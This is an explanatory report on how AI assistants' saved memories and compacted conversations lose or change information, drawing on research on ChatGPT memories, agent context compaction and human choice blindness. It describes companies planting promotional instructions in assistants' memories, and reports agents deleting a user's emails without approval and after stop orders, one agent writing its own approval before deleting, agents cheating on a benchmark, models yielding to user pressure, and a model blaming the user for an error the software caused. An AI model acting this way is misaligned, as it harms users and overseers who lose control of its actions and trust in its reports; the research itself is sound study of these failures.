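Word overlap is a poor test for the error that matters to the tenant. If someone writes "The tenant owes 60 days' notice" and ChatGPT stores "The tenant owes 30 days' notice", five of the six words match, for a score of 83%. The comparison with earlier memories would also give a high score to a new entry that repeats an old mistake, because the mistake is already part of the history. Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones. If that is also true of dreaming, a false memory of a trip to Singapore could affect later entries about the user's travel habits.

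A second test came closer to measuring accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge whether each memory followed from the user's history:

| GPT-4o's judgment | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two of the researchers checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Some of the low ratings were undeserved because the information was in an uploaded file that GPT-4o could not see. Others were deserved because ChatGPT had inferred too much. For example, one person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the person may have been making a playlist for a friend, and the guess is stored as if it were a fact.

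Most saved memories had decent support, but perhaps one in eleven had little or none. On average, that is almost three doubtful entries for each person who had any. Many would be trivial, but the researchers estimated that 28% of all the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data from specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI says it steers ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details unless the user explicitly asks. But 7% is more than 140 entries, and the researchers detected only 84 requests to remember anything, so at least some of the sensitive entries were saved without a detected request. These estimates are rough because GPT-4o did the labelling and matched the human annotators only 74% of the time.

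GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the memories. Most of it concerned what people wanted, but ChatGPT had also stored fears, loneliness and one user's reliance on its advice because doctors were hard to reach. An entry about a user's fear of failure is harder to check than a wrong date on a lease, and a user who reads such an entry may start to wonder whether the assistant has noticed something true.

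In the last part of the study, the researchers trained open models to predict what ChatGPT would store from a message and to suggest a less revealing wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a general question about strategies for quitting. The researchers rated 78% to 84% of the predicted memories as very similar to the real ones. They built the tool to protect privacy, but previewing the predicted memory could also let people correct an entry before ChatGPT stores it.

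The study has two important limits as evidence on silent revision. Its data come from the older saved list, not the system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. And although the "bio" tool could add, update or delete entries, Dash and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,050 entries replaced existing ones. They show that ChatGPT usually selected what to save, but how often it later revised what it had saved is still unknown, and this matters more with dreaming.

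The figures also cover only ChatGPT. Anthropic and Google have added memory to Claude and Gemini, but each company decides what its assistant stores, so neither the 96% figure nor ChatGPT's controls can be assumed to apply to them.

### Memories planted by other companies

A memory can also come from someone other than the user or the provider. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had tried to plant promotional instructions in the memories of AI assistants, using more than 50 prompts. These figures don't measure how often an assistant stored the instructions or how many recommendations changed as a result.

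If such an instruction did work, the tenant might ask for a moving company and be given the name of a firm that had planted an entry in her saved memories. She would take it as the assistant's own recommendation. Even if she found the entry praising the firm, she might not be suspicious. Judging by the donated data, people did not ask for most of their saved memories to be stored, so one she doesn't remember requesting would not seem unusual.

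A prose summary could make a planted entry harder to spot, because it may leave the entry out or blend it with things she did say. ChatGPT can also draw on more material than before, including, on some plans, files and connected apps such as Gmail, which contain plenty of text that other people wrote. If Sources lists the email or chat behind a recommendation, she can open it and see who wrote the words, but otherwise she has no obvious way to tell a planted preference from one of her own.

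## Tests of what models lose, and fail to notice, when a conversation is rewritten

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an open-source program called OpenClaw to her email. OpenClaw is an agent, which means its model can take actions, such as running commands, as well as reply. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In the post that Willison (2026) copied to his blog, she wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and started deleting messages. She told it three times from her phone to stop, and when that failed, she ran to the computer hosting it.

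Her screenshot is good evidence that the agent issued commands to delete mail in bulk and carried on after she objected. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails, but the entry rests on one press report and adds little. Her explanation is harder to check because the post doesn't include the summary the agent wrote. It also can't fully explain what happened, because the compaction took place before she sent her orders to stop and so did not remove them. The orders may not have reached the model while it was running commands, or it may have ignored them.

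Her account shows that an agent can act against an instruction it was following earlier, and it suggests compaction as a possible explanation. It takes experiments to find out how often this happens and whether compaction causes it.

### How compaction loses an instruction

When a context passes a set length, compaction replaces it with a summary, usually written by the model doing the work, and the model continues from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most coding agents wait until the context window is 90% to 95% full. But *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work, a length that a lease and a few questions about it could reach.

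At the next compaction, the model summarizes the first summary and the conversation since then, so an instruction that the first summary left out stays out unless the user repeats it.

Summaries also don't grow much when there is more to summarize. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) tested four models that anyone can download. As the conversation grew from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000, the average summary grew only from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000, or about 3% of the longest conversation. Asking for a "very detailed" summary barely changed this. When the researchers had a model summarize the same 96,000-token conversation ten times, the summaries differed in length and content, so whether a particular detail survives depends partly on chance.

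A summary can also change what it keeps. Chen and colleagues examined failures by two open models in coding and web research, and about 90% of them came from omissions. In one of the remaining failures, the user wanted calls to a function removed from one file but left alone in a second. The summary changed this to "Remove the function from everywhere", and the agent broke the program by doing so. These results suggest that a summary would more often drop the tenant's notice period than change it from 60 days to 30. If it were dropped, the model would have to ask her, look it up or guess.

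Products differ in how much of this they announce, from Dartmouth's editable summary to Claude's occasional "organizing its thoughts" message. A bare notice would have helped Yue only a little, because she needed to know that one particular sentence was missing.

### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated her story as an experiment. They filled an inbox with 460 emails, mostly from the public archive of the energy company Enron, and gave it to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A scripted user asked the model to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. The scripted user then said something like "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

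| | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary still included the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

These rates are less precise than they look, because the researchers made only 20 summaries and continued each with five different phrases. The instruction survived in 5 of those 20 summaries. The zero rate before compaction also comes from 20 separate runs. Still, the contrast is large, and the comparison with the restated instruction is fair because both versions started from the same summaries and the same inboxes.

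The agent's behavior makes sense given its context. In the session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. A model with only that summary would take "Keep going" as permission. But the user remembers the original request, and so thinks the assistant has broken its word.

Restating the instruction more than halved the number of sessions with deletions, but 13 sessions still had them, which is a lot for an order the user had just repeated. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The software did not block deletions that the user had not approved. Such a check would have protected the inbox whatever the summary contained.

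The OpenClaw prompt explicitly calls for "any constraints, preferences, or requirements mentioned by user" under a separate heading, but three quarters of the summaries omitted the instruction.

### Retention and effective retention

To test whether this extends beyond email, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task that continue to apply afterwards. Examples include using metric units, drafting messages without sending them, and never writing the user's phone number in a file. They put one constraint at a time into the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens, then compacted the history using various methods.

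They measured two things. Retention is the share of instructions still present in the summary, including in paraphrase. GPT-5.4 judged this, and it agreed with a human on all 50 summaries that both checked. Effective retention measures behaviour. The researchers gave a model a request and two possible replies, one of which obeyed the instruction. For example, the user asks it to email Sarah, and it can either draft the message or send it. They then compared how often the model chose the obedient reply under different conditions:

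effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the instruction) ÷ (compliance with a fresh reminder − compliance without the instruction)

A score of 1 means the summary worked as well as a reminder, and 0 means the result was the same as if the user had never given the instruction. The figures below are for gpt-oss-120b, with OpenClaw's prompt and a history of an agent using tools.

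| What the model had in its context | Obedient replies |
|---|---|
| Full history without the instruction | 46.1% |
| Full history with the instruction at the start | 65.1% |
| Summary of the history that contained the instruction | 60.7% |
| Summary with the instruction added at the end | 98.4% |

Compaction preserved 14.6 points of a possible 52.3, so effective retention was about 28%. Plain retention was 36%.

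The model did not do very well with the full history either. The whole instruction was still there, but 100,000 tokens back, and the model followed it only 4.4 percentage points more often than after compaction. The multiple-choice format may partly explain why the gap was so small. When Wang and colleagues tested six of the instructions and let the model write freely and call tools, it followed them 73.4% of the time with the full history, 31.8% after compaction, and almost every time with a fresh reminder. This version is closer to how people use an agent, so its larger gap probably deserves more weight. In both versions, the model followed instructions less often with the full history than with a reminder.

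A small effective-retention score may not reflect any retention. One method that shortens text by deleting words retained none of the instructions in this history, yet it scored 7.5%. The shorter context apparently changed the model's choices for some other reason.

Wang and colleagues report that the methods retained 17% of instructions on average. This is an unweighted average of 24 results, so it reflects their mix of methods more than any assistant a person might use. Six of the results come from two methods that don't write summaries and retained almost nothing. The open models' summaries retained about 9%. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model tested, averaged about 50%, but its results ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the prompt and the type of history.

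The results were worst for chat, where no open model retained more than 3.3%. But the researchers built each chat history by joining about 128 real ChatGPT conversations, matched roughly by topic. The instruction came in the first message, with some 250 user messages after it, and a person might also leave it out of a one-page summary. Someone who uses a single chat for everything for a year might have a history like this, but the tenant's would be more coherent.

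The loss also occurred with 126 instructions that people wrote in real software requests on GitHub. The best method retained 28.6% of them, so artificial histories can't be the only cause.

Whether an instruction survived depended partly on when and how the user gave it. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, an instruction at the start of the history survived 36% of the time, one in the middle 57%, and one at the end 80%. People tend to state their conditions at the start, where they were least likely to survive in these tests. Halving the history raised the survival rate for instructions at the start to 59%. Adding "This is an important constraint" helped somewhat, as did repeating the instruction, though mostly over the first ten repeats.

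### Keeping instructions in a separate list

Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a small model checks each user message, as it arrives, for an instruction meant to last. If it finds one, it adds a one-sentence version to a list, along with the user's words that support it. The list is kept outside the conversation, so compaction can't affect it, and the software attaches it to the end of every summary.

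This method retained between 90% and 95% of the instructions, depending on the type of history. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, close to the level with a fresh reminder. Telling the summarizer instead to preserve every lasting instruction raised retention in the chat histories only to 25% with one model and 38% with another. It seems to be much easier to choose what to keep when the user says it than to pick it out of 100,000 tokens later. Processing the user messages in a whole chat history took at most 13 seconds.

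The test was favourable because the standard instructions began with "For the rest of this session", which makes them easy to recognize as lasting. Wang and colleagues describe how the list grows but not how it drops an instruction the user later withdraws. If Yue had told her agent in the morning to delete nothing and in the afternoon to go ahead without asking, both instructions might have ended up on the list.

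The bigger problem for the tenant is that the list is for instructions. The small model is instructed to ignore background facts, so it would keep "always quote the clause you rely on" but leave out the 60 days, and her notice period would still depend on the summary.

### Why benchmark scores hardly change

Salle and colleagues tested whether the information lost in compaction makes agents worse at their work, a decline developers would probably notice. They gave stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, long jobs such as reproducing a research paper's code. Lowering the compaction threshold from 380,000 to 160,000 tokens raised the average number of compactions in a run from one or two to as many as 28. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. But the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window,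 fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold.

The summaries also left out rules the agent had been given. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent has to rebuild a program using only its documentation and observed behavior. Its instructions contain three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth was missing 1.93.

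Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. This difference may explain part of the increase over a run, because Claude Opus 4.6 compacted less often, so the later summaries came mostly from the other two models.

Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". The goal never changes and the agent's work is in files, so after a compaction it can read them to see what it has built and what is left to do. The files don't contain the rules against cheating, but the score depends on whether the finished program works, so an agent can forget every rule and still score well.

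A chat assistant has much less to reread outside the conversation. The tenant pasted her lease into the chat, so both the lease and the answer about it exist only there. If she had uploaded it as a file that the assistant could reopen, her situation would be closer to that of the coding agents. Even a complete backup may not help by itself. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to disk before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. No model's scores improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the research papers. This matters for Anthropic's statement that Claude can refer back to the preserved chat, because Claude would have to notice that something was missing before it had a reason to look.

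The researchers then examined 44 real coding sessions in which people gave an agent instructions as they worked. They extracted 269 instructions that still applied when the agent compacted its context.

| Type of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review | 36% |
| What to leave alone | 37% |
| All types | 19% |

Instructions about how to work disappeared about six times as often as those about what to build. A second, stricter AI judge put the overall loss at 24.5% and found the same broad pattern.

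Real users' instructions survived 81% of the time in the coding sessions, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' study. The coding sessions ran on Claude Code, a commercial agent, and the instructions concerned the task at hand, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly planted theirs in unrelated material. The 81% figure is probably closer to what someone using a good commercial agent would experience after one compaction. Neither study tested ordinary consumer chats or GPT-6, which ChatGPT now uses.

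Agents also usually didn't break the rules that summaries dropped. In ProgramBench, they broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of the cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% of those where the summary had kept it. In the coding sessions, among instructions that became relevant again, agents broke 29% of those the summary had dropped and 19% of those it had kept. Both differences could be due to chance. When Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in ProgramBench, it usually started before its first compaction.

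The effect was much larger in the inbox experiment, probably because the forgotten instruction was all that had kept the agent from taking the obvious next step. An agent halfway through writing a program has less reason to go online and download the original. By the same reasoning, a lost detail will do the most harm in a chat when the user's next question depends on it.

### Telling a model that it said the opposite

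An assistant that noticed a change to its earlier words could at least warn the user. One way to test whether models notice is to leave the record intact but misreport what it says. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted this method from experiments on people. Each of fifteen models read two replies to a question, chose the better one and explained why. The next message attributed the opposite choice to the model ("Great, so you preferred Response A"), even though its real answer was still in the context.

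Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When DeepSeek-V3 accepted the statement in a pilot test, it also changed its reasons. It had called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive", but then praised the same text as "focused, clear, and relevant".

Wu then repeated the test with the models answering only with a letter, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly easier to mislead, while six still objected almost every time. DeepSeek-R1 could have objected because the letter was still in the context, but it had apparently been relying on its written reasons, which contradicted the false statement more obviously than a single letter did. A summary that reduces a page of reasoning about a lease to "notice: 60 days"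 might leave a model similarly easy to mislead.

Pressure changed models' answers far more often than misreporting did. When the user described the choice correctly but said the other reply was much better, the typical model switched 91% of the time. Switching on a matter of taste is not a serious fault, and these models are older than the ones in today's products. But if the tenant writes "I'm sure it's 30 days" and the assistant agrees, she learns very little about what it told her before.

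### Changing the model's own words

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning that four open models write before they answer. Without a warning, the models detected the edits no better than chance. When warned that someone might have altered the text, they did only slightly better. On two of the three sets of questions, they mostly failed to notice even when the second half of their reasoning was missing.

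The models' success depended heavily on the kind of edit. When the researchers told them that there was one change and asked where it was, the models could often find an irrelevant sentence (42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one set of questions), but they almost never found a reworded or missing step. They did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own, which suggests that they were spotting text that looked out of place rather than recognizing what they had written. An answer about a lease would still look normal if a 60 were changed to a 30, so a model might miss that edit.

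Models seldom explain even a blatant change correctly. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word such as "scarf" while 19 open models were answering simple questions. All 19 became less certain of their next words, and most answers became repetitive or incoherent. Some models remarked on the odd word in almost half of their answers and others in hardly any, but the models said that a word had been substituted in fewer than one answer in a thousand.

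The models that did comment usually made up an innocent explanation. One apologized for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Another, whose answer about the alphabet now contained "doormat", attributed the word to a typing error by the user. These were small models tested under strange conditions, and no chat service inserts random nouns. The second reply is still worrying because it blamed the user for an error the software had caused. Someone who got a reply like that about a notice period might doubt their own question.

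Larger commercial models do somewhat better. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as praise for blockbuster games from a model that consistently prefers indie ones. They then asked the model whether it had written its earlier words. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that was its own. The rate appears to be lowest for a complete earlier reply, the case most like an altered chat. With much stronger hints, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

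Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was less reliable in a different test. When the same researchers showed it records of coding work, it denied having written nearly all of them, including most of its own successful work. An assistant's denial that it wrote something can therefore be as wrong as a claim that it did.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how Claude models decide whether words are their own by forcing a random word into their replies and asking whether they had meant to say it. The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident. But when Lindsey altered Claude Opus 4.1's internal activity so that the word's meaning was present before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. The same alteration made after the word had no such effect.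 The model was apparently checking the word against traces of what it had been about to say.

Those traces come from processing the earlier text, but after a compaction the model has only the summary. If the summary gives the tenant's notice period as 30 days, a better model might notice that this is unusual for her kind of lease. But it could not find out that it had once told her 60 days unless the service let it search the original chat.

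## Experiments on people whose notes or choices were secretly changed

The tenant read the first answer herself, so unlike the model, she can compare the screen with what she remembers. Psychologists have tested how much such a memory helps by secretly altering people's saved notes, recorded choices and written statements and handing them back. The share of people who noticed ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the experiment.

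### A word added to a saved list

In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), 72 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada listened to recorded lists of about 20 unrelated words, spaced four seconds apart, and typed each word into a computer file as they heard it. The file then disappeared while they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When it came back, they wrote down the words from the recording on paper, consulting the file freely, and rated from 0% to 100% how sure they were that they had heard each one.

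Nothing unusual happened with the first three lists. During the counting after the fourth list, a researcher behind a partition opened the student's file and added a word. The word went at the top for half the students and in the middle for the others. The lists differed in length, so one extra line would not stand out.

All 72 students copied out the added word. Their mean confidence in it was 79% when it was in the middle and 46% when it was at the top, compared with 89% for the words they had really heard. Students were split when the word was at the top, with about as many more than 80% sure of it as 20% sure or less.

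Nineteen students, 17 of them in the group with the word at the top, copied it and then rated their confidence in it at 0%. They may have trusted the file when deciding what to write and their own memory when rating it, or they may have thought they were supposed to copy everything. There was no penalty for leaving the word in. The 100% figure therefore overstates how many were fooled. If a rating of at least 50% counts as believing the word, 86% of the middle group and 47% of the top group believed it. The tenant might behave like those 19 students, writing 30 days in her letter because the screen shows 30, even though she doesn't feel she has read it before.

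The researchers then asked increasingly pointed questions.

| | Word at the top | Word in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Showed at least partial knowledge of the change when asked whether anything stood out in the last list | 44% | 14% |
| Picked out the word after learning that one might have been added | 53% | 28% |
| Copied the word with 100% confidence and reported nothing relevant on the open questions | 25% | 42% |

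Guessing would have found the right word about 5% of the time, so the students had some sense of which word was foreign. Even so, most of the middle group chose a word they had heard. The advantage for words at the top largely disappeared in a later experiment with a different test, so it may not be reliable.

### From the file into memory

In two further experiments, one with 40 students and the other with 120, participants took a surprise memory test without the file after finishing with the last list. They saw words one at a time and said whether each had been on the last recording.

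| Type of word | Said yes, 40 students | Said yes, 120 students |
|---|---|---|
| Really on the last list | 66% | 70% |
| Added by the researcher | 60% | 48% |
| From the list before | 40% | 35% |
| New | 2.5% | 4% |

In the smaller experiment, students accepted the added word about as often as the real ones. In the larger one, they could tell the difference, but nearly half still said they had heard a word that was never on the recording.

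Risko and colleagues call this a false memory. Part of it is probably a failure of source memory, which is memory of where information came from. The students had seen the added word in their own file a few minutes earlier and could have mistaken that for hearing it. They made a similar mistake with words from the previous list. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between those words and the added one was no longer statistically significant in either experiment.

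For the tenant, the distinction may not matter much. If she reads 30 in the old chat and closes it, she could later feel sure that the assistant said 30 on the first evening. Checking the record would then have damaged her only independent memory. In the larger experiment, doubting the added word at first sight gave some protection. Of the students who rejected it while looking at the file, 26% still "remembered" it afterwards, compared with 54% of those who had accepted it.

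### Why people miss the change

People make less effort to remember what they expect to look up. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021) tested this with a task in which people copied a pattern and could rely on the display instead of their memory. Relying on the display made them faster but left them with a poorer memory of what they had copied. This effect was clearest when they did not expect a memory test, as is also the case for someone reading an assistant's answer.

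People who remember something poorly also make more errors when recalling it. In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (2025), people who had relied on their saved lists wrongly recalled an average of 2.60 words that were not on the final list, compared with 1.15 for people who had not. The researchers did not test this difference because errors were too few.

People also have an easy explanation for not recognizing something in their notes. A student who knows she didn't try to memorize the list won't be alarmed when a word on it seems unfamiliar. Neither the first three lists nor years of using files that don't change by themselves had given her any reason to doubt the file.

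A person's memory may still register that something is wrong even when they accept the change. In the larger experiment, students who accepted the added word in the middle of the list took about 1.6 seconds on average to respond to it, compared with 1.1 seconds for a real word in the same position.

### Whether a warning makes people more discerning

In *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people were protected by learning that someone had already tampered with the file, or by not expecting to have the file at all. They preregistered all three experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data.

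In Experiment 1, 32 students went through the usual four lists. The researchers then revealed which word they had added to the fourth list and asked whether the students had noticed it. The students then went through a fifth list, to which the researchers also added a word. Experiment 2 repeated this online with 160 people but told only half of them about the first change. These participants typed the words they believed they had seen, so a habit of answering yes could not explain why they accepted the added one. In Experiment 3, with another 160 people, the researchers told half that they would not get their fourth list back, but returned it to everyone with a word added.

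| | Accepted the added word | Accepted a genuine word |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, before the notice | 94% | 100% |
| Experiment 1, after the notice | 72% | 100% |
| Experiment 2, before the notice | 78% | 93% |
| Experiment 2, after the notice | 41% | 90% |
| Experiment 2, fourth list, group without notice | 65% | 94% |
| Experiment 2, fifth list, group without notice | 58% | 88% |
| Experiment 3, expected to have the list | 66% | 94% |
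| Experiment 3, did not expect to have the list | 44% | 91% |

In Experiment 2, acceptance of the alterations fell by 37 percentage points with the notice and by 7 without it, so the notice probably reduced acceptance by about 30 points, a large effect for one sentence. But two in five people who had just learned that the researchers had altered their list still accepted the next alteration, about a minute after typing the original words.

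The result of Experiment 3 fits the idea of weak encoding, since people who expected to lose the list had a reason to learn it. Pereira and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that unexpectedly getting the list back made these people wary.

On this measure, the notice made people more discerning. If it had only made them suspicious of everything in the file, they would have rejected more genuine words too, but they rejected hardly any more. People accepted nearly all the genuine words, so the experiments could have detected a drop in acceptance but not a rise.

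This reassuring result may depend on how recently people had typed the genuine words. If the notice makes a person require a stronger feeling of recognition before accepting any word, words typed a minute ago will still pass and the added word will not. The person will then appear to have become better at telling them apart, even if they have only become stricter. After three weeks, most of what the assistant said will feel only vaguely familiar, and the same strictness would lead the tenant to doubt lines that nobody had changed.

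An exploratory analysis also suggests that some of the people who caught the change tended to reject more words in general. In Experiment 2, people who rejected the added word on the fourth list had accepted only 80% of the genuine words on the first three lists, before anything was changed, while the others had accepted 93%. The gap was almost the same in Experiment 3.

Surveys that ask users whether they noticed a past change may overstate how many did. In Experiment 2, 40% of those asked said they had noticed the first added word, but only 22% had left it out of their answers. At least some of those who said they had noticed the word but still included it had probably noticed nothing until the researchers told them.

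A standing line such as "AI can make mistakes" may be a poor substitute for telling a user that a particular answer has changed. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 669 people wrote down their opinions and saw versions rewritten by AI. Without a warning, 57.8% preferred the AI's version to their own. Pop-up warnings that AI might distort their writing had no reliable effect on this preference, or on how often people edited the AI's text. Participants could see the changes, so the experiment tested whether they objected to them, not whether they would notice them.

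### Choice blindness

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one's recorded choice has been swapped for another. People often then give reasons for the choice they did not make. In the original experiment, which Johansson and colleagues published in 2005, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and picked the more attractive face. In 3 of 15 trials, the researcher used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. *This is the person you selected* (2014) reports that participants missed 308 of the 354 swaps, or 87%. When the researchers described the trick and asked participants whether they would have noticed it, the vast majority were confident they would have.

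That confidence matters for silent revision, because a user who is sure of spotting a changed record has no reason to keep a copy.

Later experiments also found choice blindness for tastes, smells, political opinions and financial decisions, but how often people accept the changes varies widely. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) summarizes experiments in which people accepted 41% of swaps when the choice was which stranger they had just spoken to, but only 10% of changes to their answers about their own past misbehavior. In another set of experiments, where people picked out individuals from a filmed crime, they accepted at most 6%. The 87% rate for faces therefore can't be generalized to all recorded choices.

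Wu, whose experiment on misinforming models about their own choices is described above, also ran a version on people. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies and selected the better reply in each pair. In four of these trials, the next page showed only the reply they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify their choice.

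Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had compared two replies to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and had selected the one about Venus shining in the morning sky and becoming associated with the Devil. The page displayed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information" and repeated the part about brightness, which was not in the reply they had selected.

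That example is not typical. Only 42 of the 200 justifications clearly drew on the swapped reply. Another 69 described the reply the person had originally selected, and 71 were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". Wu's team sorted the justifications with language models and checked the results by hand. People who justified their original choice had either not read the page carefully or had remembered the choice well enough to ignore the swap. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had objected to none of them but described the manipulation afterwards.

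Wu was studying how companies collect human ratings to train models, where it makes no difference whether a rater who said nothing had noticed the swap. It matters a lot for trust, because a user who notices a changed reply and says nothing may rely on the assistant less, and the company would receive no complaint. The 91% is therefore better read as the share of swaps that drew no objection than as the share that deceived someone.

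### Statements that people had written themselves

Some researchers have altered people's own accounts of a crime, which those people had more reason to get right than a preference between two chatbot replies.

Stille and colleagues showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and asked them to rate how much they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses". While each participant was busy, an experimenter used hidden stickers to change three of the answers. Participants then had to explain each answer aloud. They accepted 39% of the altered answers and corrected the rest. On a later questionnaire, 68% of the accepted answers had shifted towards the alteration, while 19% of the unaltered answers had changed at all.

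The corrections are at least as relevant to the tenant, because 46 of the 54 people who saw that an answer was wrong never suspected that anyone had changed it. They assumed that they had made the mistake themselves, such as by misreading a statement or marking the wrong side. One apologized for having been "sloppy", though the experimenters had made the error. This is what a loss of self-trust would look like on a small scale. The corrections also did not fully restore the original answers, as 64% of the new marks were closer to the alteration than the original marks had been.

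Witness statements have also been altered outside the laboratory. According to Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?*, investigations into the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 96 people died in a crush at a football match, found that police had deliberately altered 164 testimonies.

*Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2017) reports the experiment closest to the conditions of a chat log. Participants watched a film of an assault, typed an account in their own words, saved it and printed it. The researchers then changed up to four details in the saved file, such as the color of a woman's hair or whether the attacker pushed the victim to the ground. Participants reread the statement and answered questions about it either within 30 minutes, after 48 hours or after about a month.

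| Delay | Changes detected during the reading or interview | Changes detected in total, including on a later questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 74% | 89% |
| 48 hours | 75% | 88% |
| One month | 37% | 54% |

These people did much better than the students with the word lists, at least for the first two days. They also objected to unchanged details only 23 times across all three experiments.

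Part of the drop to 54% after a month occurred because the researchers replaced one of the four details in the last experiment. The new detail was whether two bystanders had left on foot, and participants caught only 10% of the changes to it. For the three details that stayed the same throughout, total detection was about 90%, then 84%, then 69%, so a month still clearly made changes harder to spot.

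Earlier experiments that Sagana and colleagues summarize found lower detection rates when someone else had transcribed a spoken statement. In one, people detected 55% of the changes after a day and 27.5% after two weeks. In another, people who knew they should look for errors found 72% when they read the statement aloud themselves but only 15% when the experimenter read it to them. Users who have an assistant read an old answer aloud may likewise miss more changes than if they read it aloud themselves.

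People who distrusted their own memory were also more likely to accept the false details. If a silent change leads people to blame themselves, as most of the people with the stickers did, they may be easier to mislead the next time.

### How far this reaches a chat log

Risko and colleagues argue that their results almost certainly underestimate the problem in daily life. Their students typed every word, which helps people remember, and saw the altered list within a minute. The tenant only read the assistant's answer and came back to it three weeks later.

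The word lists are a fairly good model of ChatGPT's older saved memories, which are also lists of separate entries. If anything, an entry that someone slipped into those memories should be harder to spot. The students had typed every genuine word in the file, but in the donated memories that Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT had saved most entries without an obvious request, so a user who finds an unfamiliar entry can reasonably suppose that the assistant wrote it.

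The lists are a weaker model of a conversation because their words are unrelated, so an added word such as "pencil" doesn't contradict the rest, as a changed figure in a chat might. If the assistant had later calculated that notice given on 1 April would run until 31 May, an altered "30 days" above that sentence would look wrong to anyone who did the sum. A summary or a newly generated reply would be more dangerous than a single altered word, since a model writing the whole passage would probably make the dates agree.

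Meaningful text is no guarantee of safety, though. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate account of a police incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report on it. Errors in such a report could distort what people remembered, according to the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*

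Detection rates were high for witness statements, but the participants also had help that a chat user may lack. They remembered both the film and their statement, so a sentence about a push to the ground contradicted what they had seen. The interviewer also asked them about each altered detail in turn, whereas nobody will ask the tenant whether she is sure about the figure of 30. She can check it only against the lease, and she asked the assistant so that she wouldn't have to read the lease closely.

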